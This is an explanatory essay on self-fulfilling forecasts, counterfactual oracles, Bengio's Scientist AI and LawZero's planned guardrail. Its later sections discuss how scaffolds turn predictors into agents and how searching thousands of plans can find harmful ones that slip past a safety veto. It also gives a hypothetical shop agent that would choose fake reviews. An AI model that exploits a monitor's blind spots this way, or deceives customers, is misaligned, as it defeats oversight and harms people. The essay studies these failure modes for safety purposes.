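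Publishing a prediction can make it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company's profit after publication was 70% of what it would have made without publication, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without publication, a published forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The self-fulfilling forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

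A counterfactual oracle could also cause a bank run by accident, even though its design removes its incentive to cause harm. If the chance of a run were 60% with no forecast in the newspaper, the oracle would answer 60%, and publishing that answer would raise the chance to 90%.

For warnings, however, users often want a forecast of what would happen without the warning. If a dam will probably fail unless someone repairs it, the engineers need to know that, even though the repair will make the forecast wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) likewise recommends that predictions of future risks be self-negating. In its version of the oracle, answers are hidden only in the model that the system uses for planning, so users receive every real answer.

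Armstrong and O'Rourke's original version also limits what users can ask. To get a useful answer about whether a treatment works, they must be prepared to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

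### Treating the release as an action

Bengio and colleagues instead treat the release of a forecast as an intervention. Their scaffold looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where Q is the predictor, y the event and x the context. In the bank example, the scaffold could try every whole percentage from 0 to 100. The predictor would answer 10% for each q below 50% and 90% for the rest, so the scaffold would find both self-fulfilling forecasts. An explicit rule that people can audit then decides between them, for example by picking the one with less predicted harm, which here is 10%.

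Whoever writes the rule, rather than the network, therefore chooses which future to bring about. Most people would rather avoid a bank run. But if either of two election forecasts would come true once it was made, the rule for choosing between them would also determine the winner.

Sometimes no forecast is self-fulfilling. Perdomo notes that school counsellors often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a threshold. Suppose 80% of a group of students would graduate with help and 40% without it, and counsellors help everyone whose forecast is below 60%. Any forecast below 60% then leads to a graduation rate of 80%, and any forecast of 60% or more leads to a rate of 40%.

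When every possible forecast would be wrong, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release the one with approximately the smallest mismatch. Here that is 60%, which is 20 points too high and leaves the students without help. A forecast of 59% would be 21 points too low, but twice as many students would graduate, so the rule for choosing forecasts still matters.

Perdomo's alternative is to randomise the forecasts. If half of the students get a forecast of 60% and half get one of 59.9%, 60% will graduate overall. He proves that a learner can always efficiently find forecasts that are right on average in this sense, however people respond. But these forecasts may be almost useless. In one of his examples, forecasts close to 50% are right on average but have an expected squared error of about 0.25, while a forecast of 0% would have an error of only 0.01.

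Perdomo's method also learns by releasing forecasts and observing the outcomes. That makes it an acting learner, which consequence-invariant training does not allow.

A passive predictor has to learn from existing records how people respond to forecasts. Those records may be confounded. For example, newspapers probably published most of their gloomy forecasts about banks that were already weak. A predictor that didn't account for this would overestimate how much gloomy forecasts contribute to bank runs. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small situations in which a prediction affects the outcome, in effect experiments on the readers of forecasts, and adding the results to the training data.

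### Retraining on a world the predictor has changed

A predictor's released answers cannot affect the training run that produced it, because that run's data are fixed. But the data for a later run may include what happened after the release. The first predictor's answers then influence the second predictor's training data, even if each run follows the rules.

In the lending example, a predictor trained on customers who paid the standard rate would forecast a default rate of 8%. The lender would raise its interest rate, and 9.6% of customers would default. The next predictor would forecast 9.6%, which would lead the lender to raise its interest rate again and push the default rate to 9.92%. With more retraining, the forecast and the default rate would both approach 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call such an end point performatively stable, because further retraining doesn't change the predictor.

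Retraining provably reaches a stable point if the training loss has a suitable shape and the world responds weakly enough to changes in the predictor. Otherwise it may never settle. For example, if each point of forecast risk added 1.2 points to the default rate, successive forecasts would rise from 8% to 17.6% and then to 29.1%.

A stable predictor can still make much larger errors than the best one available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In the bank example, the result depends on the first forecast. If it is 40%, later predictors will learn from the calm that follows and forecast 10%. If it is 60%, they will learn from the panic and forecast 90%. Retraining can keep the runs going even if nobody rewards a predictor for causing them.

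After years of 90% forecasts, the records would contain many bank runs but no example of what follows a calm forecast. Even a predictor whose data included the published forecasts might therefore attribute the runs to a weak bank when the forecasts were causing the panic. The newspaper could test for this by withholding some forecasts at random, much as the counterfactual oracle's design hides some answers.

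In some settings developers can correct the later data instead. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a way to keep estimating, after a system is released, what would happen without it. In the setting it considers, retraining leaves this baseline forecast roughly unchanged. As with the counterfactual oracle, the drawback is that the baseline forecast does not minimise error in the world where people use the system.

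### A program that turns forecasts into actions

People are not the only ones who can act on a forecast. A scaffold can list the available actions, query the predictor about each of them, and carry out the one most likely to achieve a goal:

chosen action = the a that maximises P(goal | do(a), situation)

If the scaffold then adds the result to its description of the situation and repeats the process, the whole system is an agent. A shop could use such a program to sell its stock by Friday. Each morning, the program would take the previous day's sales into account, compare 200 combinations of prices and advertisements, and choose the best. The whole system would pursue sales, even though the predictor would still only output probabilities and keep no memory between queries.

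*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal for the Scientist AI, warns that users could build such an agent deliberately or by accident. Building one takes little extra code because an accurate causal model already contains the information a planner needs about its options. The queries must be about interventions, however, because a scaffold that relied on the raw recovery rates in the first clinic's record would wrongly withhold the treatment.

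Bengio now plans to build agents this way himself. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that a scaffold could query the predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He said the mathematics behind the predictor's safety argument could, with modified training, give an agent the same kind of guarantee. The paper he and his colleagues released in July does not prove this, because its bound covers only the predictor.

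### What safety carries over

An agent of this kind has some advantages over one whose goals emerged during training. Its main goal is written in the scaffold, where people can read and change it. They can also see which actions it considered, its estimate of how likely each was to succeed, and which statements contributed to those estimates. But a readable goal can still be a bad one. The shop's program might predict that fake reviews will sell more stock than honest advertisements.

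The scaffold can therefore also query the predictor about the risk of harm from each action, and veto any action that raises the risk too much compared with a default action. When the system only answers questions, the default is to withhold the answer, which is usually safe. For a program that steers a ship, sending no command could cause a collision, so its designers would have to specify a safe fallback.

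They would also need to limit the total risk. If each of 1,000 actions independently added a 0.01% chance of disaster, the veto might allow each one, but together they would add a chance of almost 10%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing an overall risk budget among the system's decisions, though they leave the details for later work.

LawZero's planned guardrail would apply the same veto to other companies' agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires such a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI system it checks. Otherwise, the system might find a plan whose harm the guardrail could not foresee.

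### Searching for mistakes

A scaffold that picks the highest-rated plan will tend to pick overrated ones, as the passive game-playing networks did. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by five percentage points in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the top-rated plan will have an estimated chance of about 66%, but its actual chance will still be 50%.

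Searching through many plans can defeat a veto in the same way. If the predictor wrongly rates one harmful plan in 1,000 as safe, a single harmful plan will probably fail the check. But a program that generates 5,000 harmful plans will find about five that pass. If those five achieve the goal better than any harmless plan, the program will choose one of them, even though nobody designed it to look for flaws in the check.

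Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some queries, and they argue that such queries become rarer as training continues. That is more reassuring for someone who asks ordinary questions than for a scaffold that tries thousands of unusual plans and acts on the highest estimate. The scaffold is likely to choose an action that the record never covered, where errors are largest.

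A second predictor could check the chosen plan. In the first example, its estimate would average the true 50% if its errors were independent of the first predictor's. But two predictors trained on the same record would probably share some mistakes about actions missing from it. Trying the plan would reveal the error, as it does for acting learners, but only after the agent had taken the risk. The scaffold could use the result in its next query, but the predictor would not learn from it until a later training run.

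None of this protects against people who want to cause harm, and a more accurate predictor would be more useful to them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists biological weapons and propaganda among the possible misuses, and says technical measures alone can't prevent them. Bengio told Wiblin that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power may be more likely than an accidental loss of control.

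### The pressure to build agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems that act would outcompete systems that only give advice. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, so it can work faster and more cheaply. Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because they could choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

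Both arguments apply to the Scientist AI. Human reviews and vetoes take time, so companies that skip them may gain an advantage. In studies, learners that choose their own data have also often outperformed passive ones. A scaffold could recover some of the benefit of active learning by using the predictor to choose experiments, but it would then be acting on the world to gain information.

Bengio accepts that there is demand for agents, but he argues that an honest predictor can become a capable one. He told Wiblin that training a system to model what is true might make it more capable than current methods do. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest in the approach if it worked better. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the leading companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. Wiblin suggested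 that a company that had fallen behind might have more reason to take the risk.

Critics doubt that the method would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and warn that it could arrive too late to matter. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. Canada and Germany have since promised such support. Training a predictor to compete with the leading models would cost billions. Bengio argues that the method can reuse much of the existing technology, because the main differences are the training objective and the format of the data. He also thinks the stakes justify trying several approaches, even if this one might not succeed in time.

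Starting with a guardrail reduces the problem, because companies could add it to the agents they already have. Some of the problem remains, because a guardrail that must be as capable as the agents it checks has to improve as quickly as they do.
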